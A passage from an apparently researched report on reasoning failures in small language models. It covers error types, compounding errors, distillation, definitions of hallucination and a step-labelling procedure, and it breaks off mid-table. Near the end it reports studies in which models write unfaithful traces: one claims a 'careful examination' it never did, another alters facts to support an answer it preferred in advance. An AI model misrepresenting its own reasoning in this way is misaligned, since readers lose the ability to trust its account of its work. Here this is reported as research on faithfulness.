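| One step missing | 18 | A grocery bill has a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. The model added the first two and left out the tip. |
| Other | 7 | Hallucinations, repeated text and symbol mapping errors |

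The ship trace multiplies the time of the outward trip by the speed of the return trip, which doesn't give the distance of either trip. Dividing the outward distance, 30 miles, by the return speed, 6 mph, gives the correct return time of 5 hours. In the grocery trace, every calculation is correct, but the step beginning with "So" wrongly treats the total without the tip as the final price.

Only a handful of the 45 errors fell outside these two groups, so the main weakness was in turning the question into the right operations. The same study supports this with another result. When Wei and colleagues asked for only an equation before the answer, the models improved little on GSM8K, which suggests that they could not go straight from the story to the mathematics. In one example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of table tennis and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. LaMDA 137B wrote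 (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The equation adds 25% of the minutes instead of a second score 25% higher than the first. It happens to equal 9, the right total, so a calculator would have corrected the model's answer without fixing its reasoning.

Wei and colleagues also found that small models failed at easy symbol mapping, such as joining the last letters of two words, even when the new question had exactly the same structure as the worked examples. Small models seemed to be weaker at arithmetic too. These observations are of models from 2022, and current small models do far better at school mathematics.

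The counts also need caution because PaLM 62B is much larger than a small model, and all 45 solutions had wrong answers, so the sample doesn't cover bad steps in solutions with correct answers. The categories describe repairs rather than causes, and a missing step could have several causes. In a coarser split of 50 LaMDA 137B traces with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct apart from a minor mistake, such as a calculation error or one missing step, and 54% had major errors in understanding or coherence. The largest PaLM model fixed many errors of every type, but Wei and colleagues point out that larger models usually also get more training compute.

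Models sometimes lack a skill for reasons that have little to do with their size. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Writing out the steps made the letters easier to count, but this depends on the model being able to spell the word.

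### How errors compound

A trace with many steps has many chances to fail. If each step is right with probability *p*, and a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, then all *n* steps are right with probability

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ right})=p^n$$

If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, all ten steps of a solution will be correct about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. A modest improvement in per-step reliability therefore makes a large difference to long solutions, and a small model can look competent on each line but still fail most long problems.

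A wrong number in line 3 can lead to more mistakes in lines 4 and 5, so real errors are not independent. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 2% of steps while its trace is still correct, and at 50% of steps once it has made one. In ten-step traces, about 6.1% of all steps would be wrong. If errors were independent, the average step reliability of 93.9% would leave 53% of traces without errors. The actual figure is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82%, because the errors are concentrated in a small share of traces.

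Differences between problems have a similar effect. If a model never errs on half of its problems and is 90% reliable per step on the other half, its average reliability is 95% per step. The formula then predicts that 60% of ten-step traces will be flawless, but the actual share is 67%. The formula is accurate only if *p* is the chance that a step is right given that every earlier step was right, and if that chance is about the same across steps and problems. Estimates of *p* should therefore leave out the steps after the first error.

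A model can sometimes recover from a mistake by correcting itself before it answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, measured how often Qwen3-8B does this in thinking mode on logic-grid puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. On every task, the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the derivations that its earlier results did not permit.

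Even if checking caught one third of the bad steps and every repair were correct, per-step reliability would rise only from 95% to 96.7%, and the chance of ten good steps from 60% to 71%. Checking can also waste tokens. When Qwen3-8B wrongly rejected a line of reasoning that could still have succeeded, the mistake typically wasted 37.5% of the trace's tokens, though it did not make a wrong answer more likely.

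### Distillation can copy the style and miss the skill

A small model trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces may learn their form without their content. The stronger model's solutions may also be too long or complicated for the small model to learn from.

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They compared training on long, reflective traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B. They also compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. The scores below, for the seven smallest students, are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

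| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

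All five student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and the larger ones did better with long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The pattern is weaker for teacher size, since both 3-billion-parameter students scored slightly higher with the large teacher. Some differences are also tiny. AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so one problem moves the average by 0.7 points, which is more than the gap between long and short traces for Llama-3.2-3B.

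The tokens whose ranking in the students' predictions changed most after training were mainly style words, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This fits the idea that the students picked up the teacher's style, but it doesn't prove that they learned nothing else, because style words are frequent and a small change in skill might affect only a few tokens.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, later repeated the Qwen experiments and added each student's score before distillation, which the original comparison lacked. In most cases, training on the teacher's traces made the student worse, so the original experiment had mostly compared how much the students declined. The students had already learned a good deal of mathematics, and further training may have overwritten some of it, though Kajitsuka and colleagues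 leave the mechanism open.

They then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. Distillation now usually helped. The smallest students did better with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a stronger 72-billion-parameter one on eight of the 11 tasks where distillation worked consistently. They did better with short traces than with long ones on only two of ten. When one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students did as well or better, largely because it solved more problems and so supplied more training examples. The individual results are noisy because each task had only about 100 test questions and most experiments were run once. The learnability gap seems to be real in some settings, but it does not hold generally for models below 3 billion parameters.

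Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence, in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, that a model can learn the style of reasoning without the skill. They blended the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions to make teachers ranging from long-winded to brief. They then trained three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on these teachers' correct solutions. The students' use of words such as "wait" and "recheck" closely followed the teacher's, but in 41 of 54 combinations of student and teacher, the student scored lower than it had before this training.

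Kim and colleagues could also edit the style separately. When they removed a small set of directions from the changes that training had made to the weights, phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" fell to between 0.2% and 10% of their previous level. When they added the same component at double strength to a student trained on short answers, the phrases appeared early in its output, but the student rarely finished a solution. The low accuracy was partly due to long answers hitting the length limit, so the scores don't measure how many steps were invalid, but they do show that frequent use of these phrases is not evidence of competent reasoning.

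Chandra and colleagues found that training on wrong solutions can help student models, which suggests that students do not mainly learn content. They trained Gemma-2-2B on 594 solutions to GSM8K problems and recorded its best test accuracy during training. It reached 29% with correct solutions written by people, 38% with traces from Gemma-2-27B that had correct answers, and 40% with traces from the same teacher that all had wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 39%, 58% and 59%.

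One reason is that a wrong answer doesn't make the whole trace wrong. In a sample of ten wrong-answer traces from the teacher, six had only minor problems. The other reason seems to be style, since the teacher's solutions resemble what the student would write anyway. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy rose from 17% to 20% when it was trained on human solutions to MATH problems that Gemma-2-27B had paraphrased without changing their content.

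The content of the traces still matters when their style is the same. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from three or four given numbers, three student models scored 34% to 38% after training on correct-answer traces and only 16% to 21% after training on wrong-answer traces. The researchers also mixed the thoroughly flawed MATH traces into the correct-answer ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 12% before any of this training. It scored 23% after training with no flawed traces, 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when every trace was flawed. A small model can evidently learn from partly valid reasoning, but training only on plausible, flawed traces made this one worse than it was before training.

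### Questions unlike the training data

A model may have learned a procedure that works only on familiar kinds of problem. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" A model that has seen many ordinary weight comparisons may answer "lead", because this version is unusual in the training data. Step-by-step reasoning could easily reach the same wrong answer from a true premise, that lead is denser than feathers.

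Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea under controlled conditions in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained models from scratch to apply two kinds of operation to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, and the other moves the letters to new positions. For example, ABCD might become NOPQ and then OPQN. The training traces included the intermediate strings. Because the researchers created all the data, they knew which combinations of operations, lengths and prompt formats were in each model's training data.

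Zhao and colleagues found that models solved problems like those in training almost perfectly but failed almost completely on some unfamiliar combinations of the same operations. Changing the problem length or prompt format also lowered their accuracy. A little further training on the new kind of problem quickly restored it, which suggests that the models had extended their coverage of the data rather than learned a general method. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends heavily on the training distribution.

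The main objection to the experiment is that it used tiny models trained only on letter puzzles. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet contains the same logical moves in thousands of settings, and this variety may allow a model to learn a rule in general form. The experiment shows that fluent steps can come from narrow pattern-matching, but its near-zero scores do not indicate how well Qwen or Llama would do.

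Results from ordinary small models look much less dramatic. In Kurtulush's test with changed names and numbers, Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 6.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost none, though these changes are mild. VibeThinker-3B's success on new programming contests is stronger evidence of transfer, but contest problems still share many techniques with older ones. How well a small model's reasoning transfers depends on how much new problems differ from its training data, which nobody outside the developer can measure properly if the data is undisclosed.

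### Missing knowledge

Some traces are wrong because they include a false fact, even though every inference is valid. Wei and colleagues gave their models a worked example about whether a pear would sink in water. The example states that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water, and concludes that the pear would float. If a model stated 1.6 instead, the same steps would lead it to conclude that the pear sinks, and checking the logic would not reveal the error.

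Small models are especially prone to this if facts take up parameters. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested models on 3,076 medical questions. Their comparison of Qwen 3.5 9B with Qwen 3.7 Plus, a larger model of undisclosed size, suggests where knowledge matters:

| Benchmark | What the question provides | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.7 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Usually a request for a single medical fact | 74.1% | 83.8% |
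| MedBullets | A patient's case | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| MedQA-USMLE | A patient's case | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| PubMedQA | The abstract of a study, with a question about it | 80.8% | 81.6% |

The larger model leads by 9.7 points when the models have to recall a fact and by only 0.8 when the evidence is in the prompt, as we would expect if the small model reasoned nearly as well and knew less. Another possible explanation is that the benchmark cannot separate good models from better ones, since all 14 models in the study scored between 74.8% and 81.6% on PubMedQA, close to the 78% of human experts. The need for knowledge alone also cannot easily explain why the two sets of patient cases give very different gaps.

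Multiple-choice options can conceal missing knowledge, because a model may recognise a fact that it could not recall. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options, Qwen 3.5 9B's score on MedBullets fell by 35.3 points to about 42%. Across six pairs of models from the same provider, the larger model's lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. However, the smaller model in a pair is not always small by the usual standard (one has 284 billion parameters), and removing the options also prevents models from reasoning by elimination.

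These results fit the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, Xu and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning takes fewer parameters than knowledge. On this view, a model can compress skills such as searching for a solution, respecting constraints and correcting errors into a small set of reusable procedures, but it has to store a vast number of facts separately, because knowing one rarely lets it work out another.

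VibeThinker-3B beats the 14-billion-parameter Phi4-Reasoning-Plus by about 21 points on the AIME26 mathematics exam, but loses to it by about 12 points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. A model cannot easily find a missing fact by thinking for longer. Giving VibeThinker more computation at test time, with many attempts and checks of their key claims, removed 57% of its errors on the HMMT25 mathematics competition but only 9% on GPQA-Diamond.

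The comparison is confounded because VibeThinker's developers focused on mathematics and code, and because mathematical claims are easier for a model to check. The hypothesis also predicts only where errors will occur, not what form they take. A model that lacks a fact may state a false premise and reason validly from it, or it may fill the gap with an invalid step, and benchmark scores don't show which happened.

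### Which failures become rarer with size

Li, Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of reasoning failures across model sizes. In their system, ARBOR, a language model first labels each step of a trace by what it does, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking something or rejecting it. An ordinary program then builds a tree of the results so far and tests each step against the tree and the rules of the puzzle. This shows whether a derivation follows, and whether a hypothesis the model dropped could still have led to a solution.

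The study tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same 254 puzzles. The table converts the study's estimates into changes in failures per 100 steps. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Failure: the model ... | 1.7B → 8B | 8B → 32B |
|---|---|---|
| derives a result that its earlier results do not permit | −36% | 0%* |
| rejects, for a false reason, a hypothesis that could still work | −52% | −22%* |
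| derives something from a hypothesis it has already rejected | −50% | −22% |
| derives the same result again | −19% | +6%* |
| checks the same result again for no reason | −18% | +6%* |
| returns to a subgoal without making progress | −16%* | −7%* |
| records the wrong outcome of a check | −10%* | −12%* |
| commits to an answer that its results or the task contradict | −33%* | −18%* |
| abandons a hypothesis that could still work | −2%* | +9%* |
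| drops a subgoal it could still achieve | +57% | +3%* |
| keeps searching after finding a correct solution | −22%* | +4%* |

No type of failure disappeared as models grew, but five became clearly rarer between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. One of the five was underivable results, the type closest to what this report calls an invalid step. From 8 to 32 billion, only reasoning from a rejected hypothesis kept getting rarer. Dropping achievable subgoals became more common at first and then levelled off.

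The remaining types showed no clear trend. One of them was committing to a contradicted answer, and Qwen3-8B traces that did this had about ten times the odds of ending wrong, compared with traces of the same length on the same task. Li, Wang and colleagues describe its rate as unchanged with size, but the 95% interval for the change between the two smaller models runs from about −58% to +5%, so their data are also compatible with a fall of more than half. A larger set of puzzles might well reveal an improvement.

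The failure rate per step doesn't directly determine accuracy either. On the full set of planning problems, the share of valid plans rose from 25.6% at 8 billion parameters to 57.1% at 32 billion, even though the overall rate of underivable results stayed the same. The larger model may make mistakes that do less damage, or recover from more of them.

The comparison covers one family of models and three kinds of puzzle with clear rules. Human experts agreed with ARBOR on 78% of the steps it flagged as unsupported deductions. The researchers tuned and tested the labelling on traces from the 8-billion-parameter model. If it is less accurate on the other two sizes, labelling errors could account for some of the differences in the table.

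## Deciding whether a bad step is a hallucination and of what kind

In the ship problem, PaLM 62B multiplied the hours of the outward trip by the speed of the return trip. Both numbers are in the question, so the model invented nothing. Some researchers would call this step a hallucination, while others would call it faulty reasoning. The choice of definition can make a reported hallucination rate several times higher or lower, so a labeller has to settle on one before counting.

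### Two classifications and where they put logic

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, sort hallucinations by comparing a model's output with a source text, such as an article to be summarised. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. It can be true and even make a summary more informative, but most researchers treat it with caution because they can't check it against the source.

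This scheme suits summaries better than reasoning. In a word problem, the source is the question. "The wire is 5 feet long" would be intrinsic, because the question gives 4 feet. "A foot is 12 inches" would be extrinsic, because the question doesn't mention it, although it is true and the solution needs it. Counting every extrinsic statement as a hallucination would therefore flag almost any trace that uses background knowledge. The answer "24 pieces" is harder to classify, because the question never states the number of pieces. The answer contradicts the question only if we include what the question implies.

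Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced this scheme with one designed for general-purpose models. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them:

- **Factual contradiction:** the model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone.
- **Factual fabrication:** the model claims that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

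A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or from the rest of the output:

- **Instruction inconsistency:** the user asks for a translation of a question, and the model answers the question instead.
- **Context inconsistency:** the model misstates where the Nile begins, although the passage it is summarising gives the source.
- **Logical inconsistency:** the steps contradict each other or the final answer.

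The example of logical inconsistency is a solution to 2*x* + 3 = 11. The model correctly gets 2*x* = 8, divides by 2 and writes *x* = 3. (The survey's discussion of the example gives the wrong answer as 4, which is in fact the right one.)

Huang and colleagues thus count some bad reasoning as hallucination, but their category of logical inconsistency covers only contradictions, and a step can be invalid without contradicting anything. The value 3 fits the category because it contradicts 2*x* = 8, but the tomato-plant step in the wire problem does not, because it contradicts nothing.

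*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also points out that a factuality hallucination can be intrinsic or extrinsic, so counts from one scheme can't be converted into the other. Huang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the output agrees with the input and with itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* warns that many researchers confuse this with the causal sense. Below, "faithful" on its own always has the causal sense.

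### One word for different errors

Even the older terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", no longer have a fixed meaning. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as information with no grounding in the model's training data, whereas Ji and colleagues check against the source text. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the input. If the input gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but counts as an intrinsic hallucination. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that recent work reserves "hallucination" for false statements and unverifiable inventions, which would exclude the answer 1998.

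Studies of reasoning also differ in what they count as a hallucination. Wei and colleagues classified PaLM 62B's hallucinations under "other" and the ship trace under "semantic understanding", so they did not count the ship trace as a hallucination.

In *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) also judged the evidence a model selected separately from how it reasoned with that evidence. They examined faulty answers and explanations from three large models of the time, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and BARD, on 14 sets of logic problems. They classed hallucination as an evidence error, in which the model uses a fact that the context contradicts or cannot verify. A model can therefore hallucinate a fact and also reason badly from it.

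| Part of the reasoning | Error | Share of faulty cases |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Selects the wrong facts or ignores necessary ones | 33.26% |
| Evidence | Hallucination | 27.46% |
| Process | Starts from an irrelevant point or an unsuitable perspective | 44.47% |
| Process | Starts well but makes a mistake on the way | 36.20% |
| Process | Lists facts and an answer without reasoning | 19.33% |

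Other researchers define hallucination much more broadly. The trustworthiness survey describes a set of verifiers called FG-PRM, each trained to find one of six types of hallucination. Three of these types are the inconsistencies in Huang and colleagues' scheme, two concern false or fabricated facts, and the last is "logical errors". Some detectors go further and treat every incorrect step as a hallucination.

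### The case for and against the broad use

The argument for calling an invalid step a hallucination has three premises:

1. A hallucination is output that a model presents as established but that is false or unsupported.
2. A model that writes "so" or "this means" presents the next statement as established.
3. If the step is invalid, the question and the earlier steps do not support that statement.

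It follows that an invalid step is a hallucination. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Most of the disagreement is about what "unsupported" means in premise 1. Ji and colleagues ask whether the source supports a statement, and a source can support a statement even when the model's reason for it is bad. The question about the wire implies that there are 8 pieces, regardless of any claim about tomatoes. A critic can therefore accept that hallucinations are unsupported by the evidence but deny that a statement is a hallucination just because the model argued for it badly. Premise 1 justifies the broad use only if "support" also covers the reasons the model gives.

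Premise 2 has exceptions. A model in thinking mode often writes something like "maybe it's 24, let me check", which presents 24 as a guess. A careful version of the broad use would not count such a guess as a hallucination until the model relies on it. Premise 3 is close to a definition, but applying it requires deciding how many obvious facts a step may leave unstated.

There are also practical reasons for and against calling both false premises and invalid inferences hallucinations. Both mislead a reader who trusts the trace, and Kalai and colleagues' theorem treats all plausible errors as one set, which suggests that a common explanation is possible. But if "hallucination" covers every mistake, it adds nothing to the word "error", and the two kinds of mistake need different remedies. Looking up the length of a foot would correct a false premise but would not stop a model from multiplying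 feet by inches.

Huang and colleagues describe the use of "hallucination" for language models as only loosely similar to its original use in psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. Another objection, that an invalid step need not invent anything, is therefore weak.

False facts and invalid steps have different remedies, which seems the best reason to reserve "hallucination" for false facts when judging written reasoning. But a study that counts only false facts can report a low hallucination rate for a model whose steps rarely follow from earlier ones, so it should also report invalid steps as a separate category.

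The definition strongly affects how many errors count as hallucinations, though it doesn't change how well the models perform. At most 7 of PaLM 62B's 45 wrong solutions (16%) were hallucinations in Wei and colleagues' sense, while the broad definition would cover nearly all of them. In Xu, Lin and colleagues' data, the broad definition would raise the share of faulty cases with a hallucination from 27% to nearly 100%.

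### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A step can also be true, valid and no help. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, developed a scheme that separates this problem from invalidity. They label each step of a proof in three ways:

- **Validity:** a step is strictly valid if it follows by the one rule that the worked examples use, which is that if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. It is broadly valid if it needs a stronger rule, and otherwise invalid.
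- **Atomicity:** an atomic step applies the rule exactly once, and a non-atomic step skips at least one intermediate conclusion.
- **Utility:** a step is misleading if it starts from statements in the correct proof but reaches a conclusion outside it.

Suppose a question states that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The task is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous.

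| The model has | It then writes | Validity | Atomic | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat | Fae is a carnivore | strict | yes | yes |
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is a mammal | strict | yes | no |
| Fae is a cat | Fae is not herbivorous | strict | no | yes |
| Cats are carnivores | Cats are mammals | broad | no | no |
| Fae is a carnivore | Every carnivore is a cat | invalid | n/a | n/a |

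Saparov and He could compute these labels because they built each problem from logic. A program generated a small hierarchy of concepts, picked a starting point and walked up the hierarchy to produce a proof of one, three or five steps. It then translated the facts and the proof into English with a simple grammar. Using the same grammar, the program could turn a model's sentences back into logic and test whether each one was provable from those before it. Most problems used invented words such as "wumpus" so that a model could not recall the answer.

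The researchers tested OpenAI models with 350 million parameters or more, giving eight worked examples in each prompt. Only the strongest, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. On the five-step problems with invented words, about 93% of its steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. In each failed proof, the researchers then looked for the first step that was not strictly valid, atomic and useful. For text-davinci-002, this step was usually valid but misleading. When several valid steps were available, the model chose the wrong one, and the longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

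In the smaller models, the first such step was more often invalid or skipped something. This supports the view that small models are especially prone to invalid steps, but the smaller models in the study performed at chance and date from 2022. The problems also involve one rule of inference and very simple sentences.

Misleading steps complicate the search for the first error. In one published trace, text-davinci-002 takes a valid but misleading step, fails to reach the goal and then writes an invalid step. A labeller who records only validity would correctly mark the invalid step as the first error but miss the earlier misleading step that led to it.

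The program is also lenient, because it accepts a step if any chain of valid inferences connects it to earlier statements, however many of those inferences the model left out. If a model guessed the right conclusion straight away, the program would label that step "strictly valid, non-atomic". For this reason, Saparov and He report stricter and looser versions of proof accuracy. They count a proof as correct if an acceptable path runs from the premises to the conclusion, so a correct proof can still contain invalid steps off that path.

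### Errors on facts the model knows

A false statement in a trace does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the category "context-sensitive factual hallucination" for cases where a model gets a fact wrong in the middle of its reasoning but answers correctly when asked about it separately.

The researchers gave 2,500 problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, compared each answer with the reference solution. If the answer was wrong, the larger model identified the earliest sentence that made the reasoning go wrong and decided whether it conflicted with the context or was a factual error. It rewrote each factual error as a self-contained question, which the researchers then asked the small model. They classified the error as a knowledge gap if the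 small model answered incorrectly and as a context-sensitive error if it answered correctly. They later repeated the classification with another judge.

| Outcome for each problem | Judge: Qwen3-235B-A22B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.32% | 64.40% |
| Conflict with the context | 7.12% | 10.20% |
| Knowledge gap | 3.80% | 4.40% |
| Context-sensitive factual error | 22.76% | 21.00% |

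Context-sensitive errors make up about 68% of the wrong traces with one judge and 59% with the other. The hallucination rate in the table also depends heavily on the definition. It is 3.8% if "hallucination" is reserved for facts the model doesn't know, but 33.7% for the same traces under Hu and colleagues' usage. Even the higher figure leaves out any bad steps behind correct answers, because the judge did not look for errors there.

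The word "factual" is misleading here because the judge's instructions also apply it to slips in arithmetic and algebra, such as 7 × 8 = 54. One example in the instructions is "If a+b=5 and ab=6, then a^2+b^2=11." The correct value is 13, so this is an invalid inference from two given premises, not a false belief about the world. The category mixes false premises with invalid steps, and the published figures don't separate them.

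The evidence that context causes these errors is also weaker than the name suggests. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of sum wrong 5% of the time, wherever the sum appears. If it makes that mistake in a trace, it will probably get the sum right when asked again, and the procedure will misclassify a random slip as an error caused by context. Having the model redo the step several times in its original context would help distinguish the two kinds of error.

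A second experiment gives some support for an effect of context. When Hu and colleagues had the larger model add irrelevant conditions to maths problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on GSM8K and from 78.0% to 71.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems. Distracting text evidently lowers accuracy, unless the larger model accidentally changed some of the correct answers, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the original errors came from distracting text.

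### Invalid steps and unfaithful traces

A faithful trace can contain an invalid step, as with the model that really did multiply feet by inches.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models use the steps they write by cutting traces short at different points, or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original trace correctly multiplies the two and gets 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The mistake changed the answer because the model was using the steps.

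A model with 175 billion parameters relied on its steps much more for some tasks than for others. The steps changed its answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA's algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they wrote steps first. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of eight tasks. The researchers suggest that the larger model could often answer without the steps. But the smallest models are not necessarily the most faithful. On six of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model also changed its answer more often than the smaller models, which gained little or no accuracy from writing steps and may not have been able to use them.

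The measure is indirect because an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the content of the steps, or stay the same because the model favours one option letter. According to the trustworthiness survey, Bentham and colleagues proposed shuffling the options to correct for this preference. The survey also reports that later studies disagree about whether larger models are less faithful. The safest conclusion is that a smaller model sometimes depends more on its written steps, which makes an invalid step more damaging.

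*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) studies "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", traces that may be both invalid and unfaithful. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has to find every positive integer *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It shows that *n* = 1 works, tries one set of numbers for *n* = 2, and then claims that "careful examination" rules out every *n* from 2 upwards. The answer is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

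To find these cases, the researchers used 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and kept only traces with correct answers. A language model identified the steps that the stated argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, then answered eight yes/no questions about each of those steps, including whether it made an obviously invalid deduction. The researchers read the flagged traces, partly to make sure that the model that wrote the trace had never acknowledged the bad step. Shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems, appearing in 65% of new traces for problems with a confirmed shortcut, against a baseline of 18.8%.

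Showing that a step is unfaithful takes more argument than showing that it is invalid. When asked in a separate conversation, the strongest models identified their own shortcuts as illogical. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the written step was not the real basis for the answer. However, people also make mistakes that they would spot on a second reading, and a model might do the same. The researchers describe Qwen 72B as broadly incompetent at these problems, so plain error is a likely explanation for many of its bad steps. The same would apply to most small models, although the study included none, since its smallest model of known size has 32 billion parameters.

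Their other experiment compared answers instead of judging individual steps. They asked models questions in both directions, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini systematically preferred the same answer to both questions in 13.5% of 4,834 pairs. Models often supported the repeated answer by changing a fact, such as a film's release date. Someone reading one trace would see only a factual error, but comparing the two suggests that the model may have chosen its answer before stating the fact.

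### A procedure for labelling steps

The procedure below leaves the word "hallucination" until last, so that people who disagree about it can still agree on the other labels.

1. **Divide the trace into steps.** Keep each conclusion together with the reason the model states for it.
2. **Check where each premise comes from.** Compare anything taken from the question with the question, and look up anything from outside. A premise that the question supplies counts as given, even if it is false. Some of Saparov and He's problems include statements such as "All mammals are cats", and a model that reasons from them has done nothing wrong.
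3. **Check the inference.** Assume that everything it rests on is true and ask whether the conclusion follows. If the model states a reason, judge that reason. Otherwise every correct answer to a maths problem would count as valid, because the question implies it.
4. **Fill any gap.** If the model leaves something out, write the missing steps. If they are routine, label the step "valid, with a gap". If they amount to solving the problem, label it unsupported.
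5. **Note whether the step helps.** A true and valid step that the solution doesn't need is misleading or redundant, not wrong.
6. **Look for corrections.** Keep the label on a step that the model later withdraws, and record where it does so.
7. **Apply a written definition of hallucination.** Leave faithfulness blank unless someone has tested it by changing the trace or the question.

Assuming in point 3 that earlier statements are true prevents double counting. Otherwise, one wrong fact near the start would make every later step look like a new error.

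As an invented example, suppose a ribbon is 3 yards long, and Ana cuts it into 4-inch pieces and gives 5 of them away. How many does she have left? Three yards are 108 inches, which make 27 pieces, so the answer is 22. A model writes five steps:

| Step | Statement | Inference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "A yard is 4 feet." | false | none | false premise, withdrawn at step 4 |
| 2. "So the ribbon is 12 feet long." | false | valid | valid inference from a false premise, withdrawn at step 4 |
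| 3. "That makes 36 pieces." | false | valid | valid, with a gap, withdrawn at step 4 |
| 4. "Wait, a yard is 3 feet, so it makes 27 pieces." | true | valid | correction, with a gap |
| 5. "She gives away an odd number of pieces, so she has 22 left." | true | invalid | true statement that does not follow from its reason |

Step 2 is false, but its only error comes from step 1. Step 3 leaves out the conversion from 12 feet to 144 inches, which is routine. Step 4 contradicts the three steps before it, so a labeller who looked only for contradictions might flag the step that corrects the solution. Step 4 also uses a fact that isn't in the question, which makes it extrinsic in Ji and colleagues' sense.

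Step 5 is the hardest to label because its result is correct but the model's stated reason doesn't establish it. The model says the number given away is odd, which would fit 24 or 26 pieces left just as well as 22. A lenient checker would still accept the step, since 27 minus 5 is 22. If the model had written only "So she has 22 left", the step would have passed, because the missing subtraction would have been routine.

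The first error is step 1, and the first error that the model never corrects is step 5. The hallucination rate depends on the definition:

| Definition of hallucination | Steps counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
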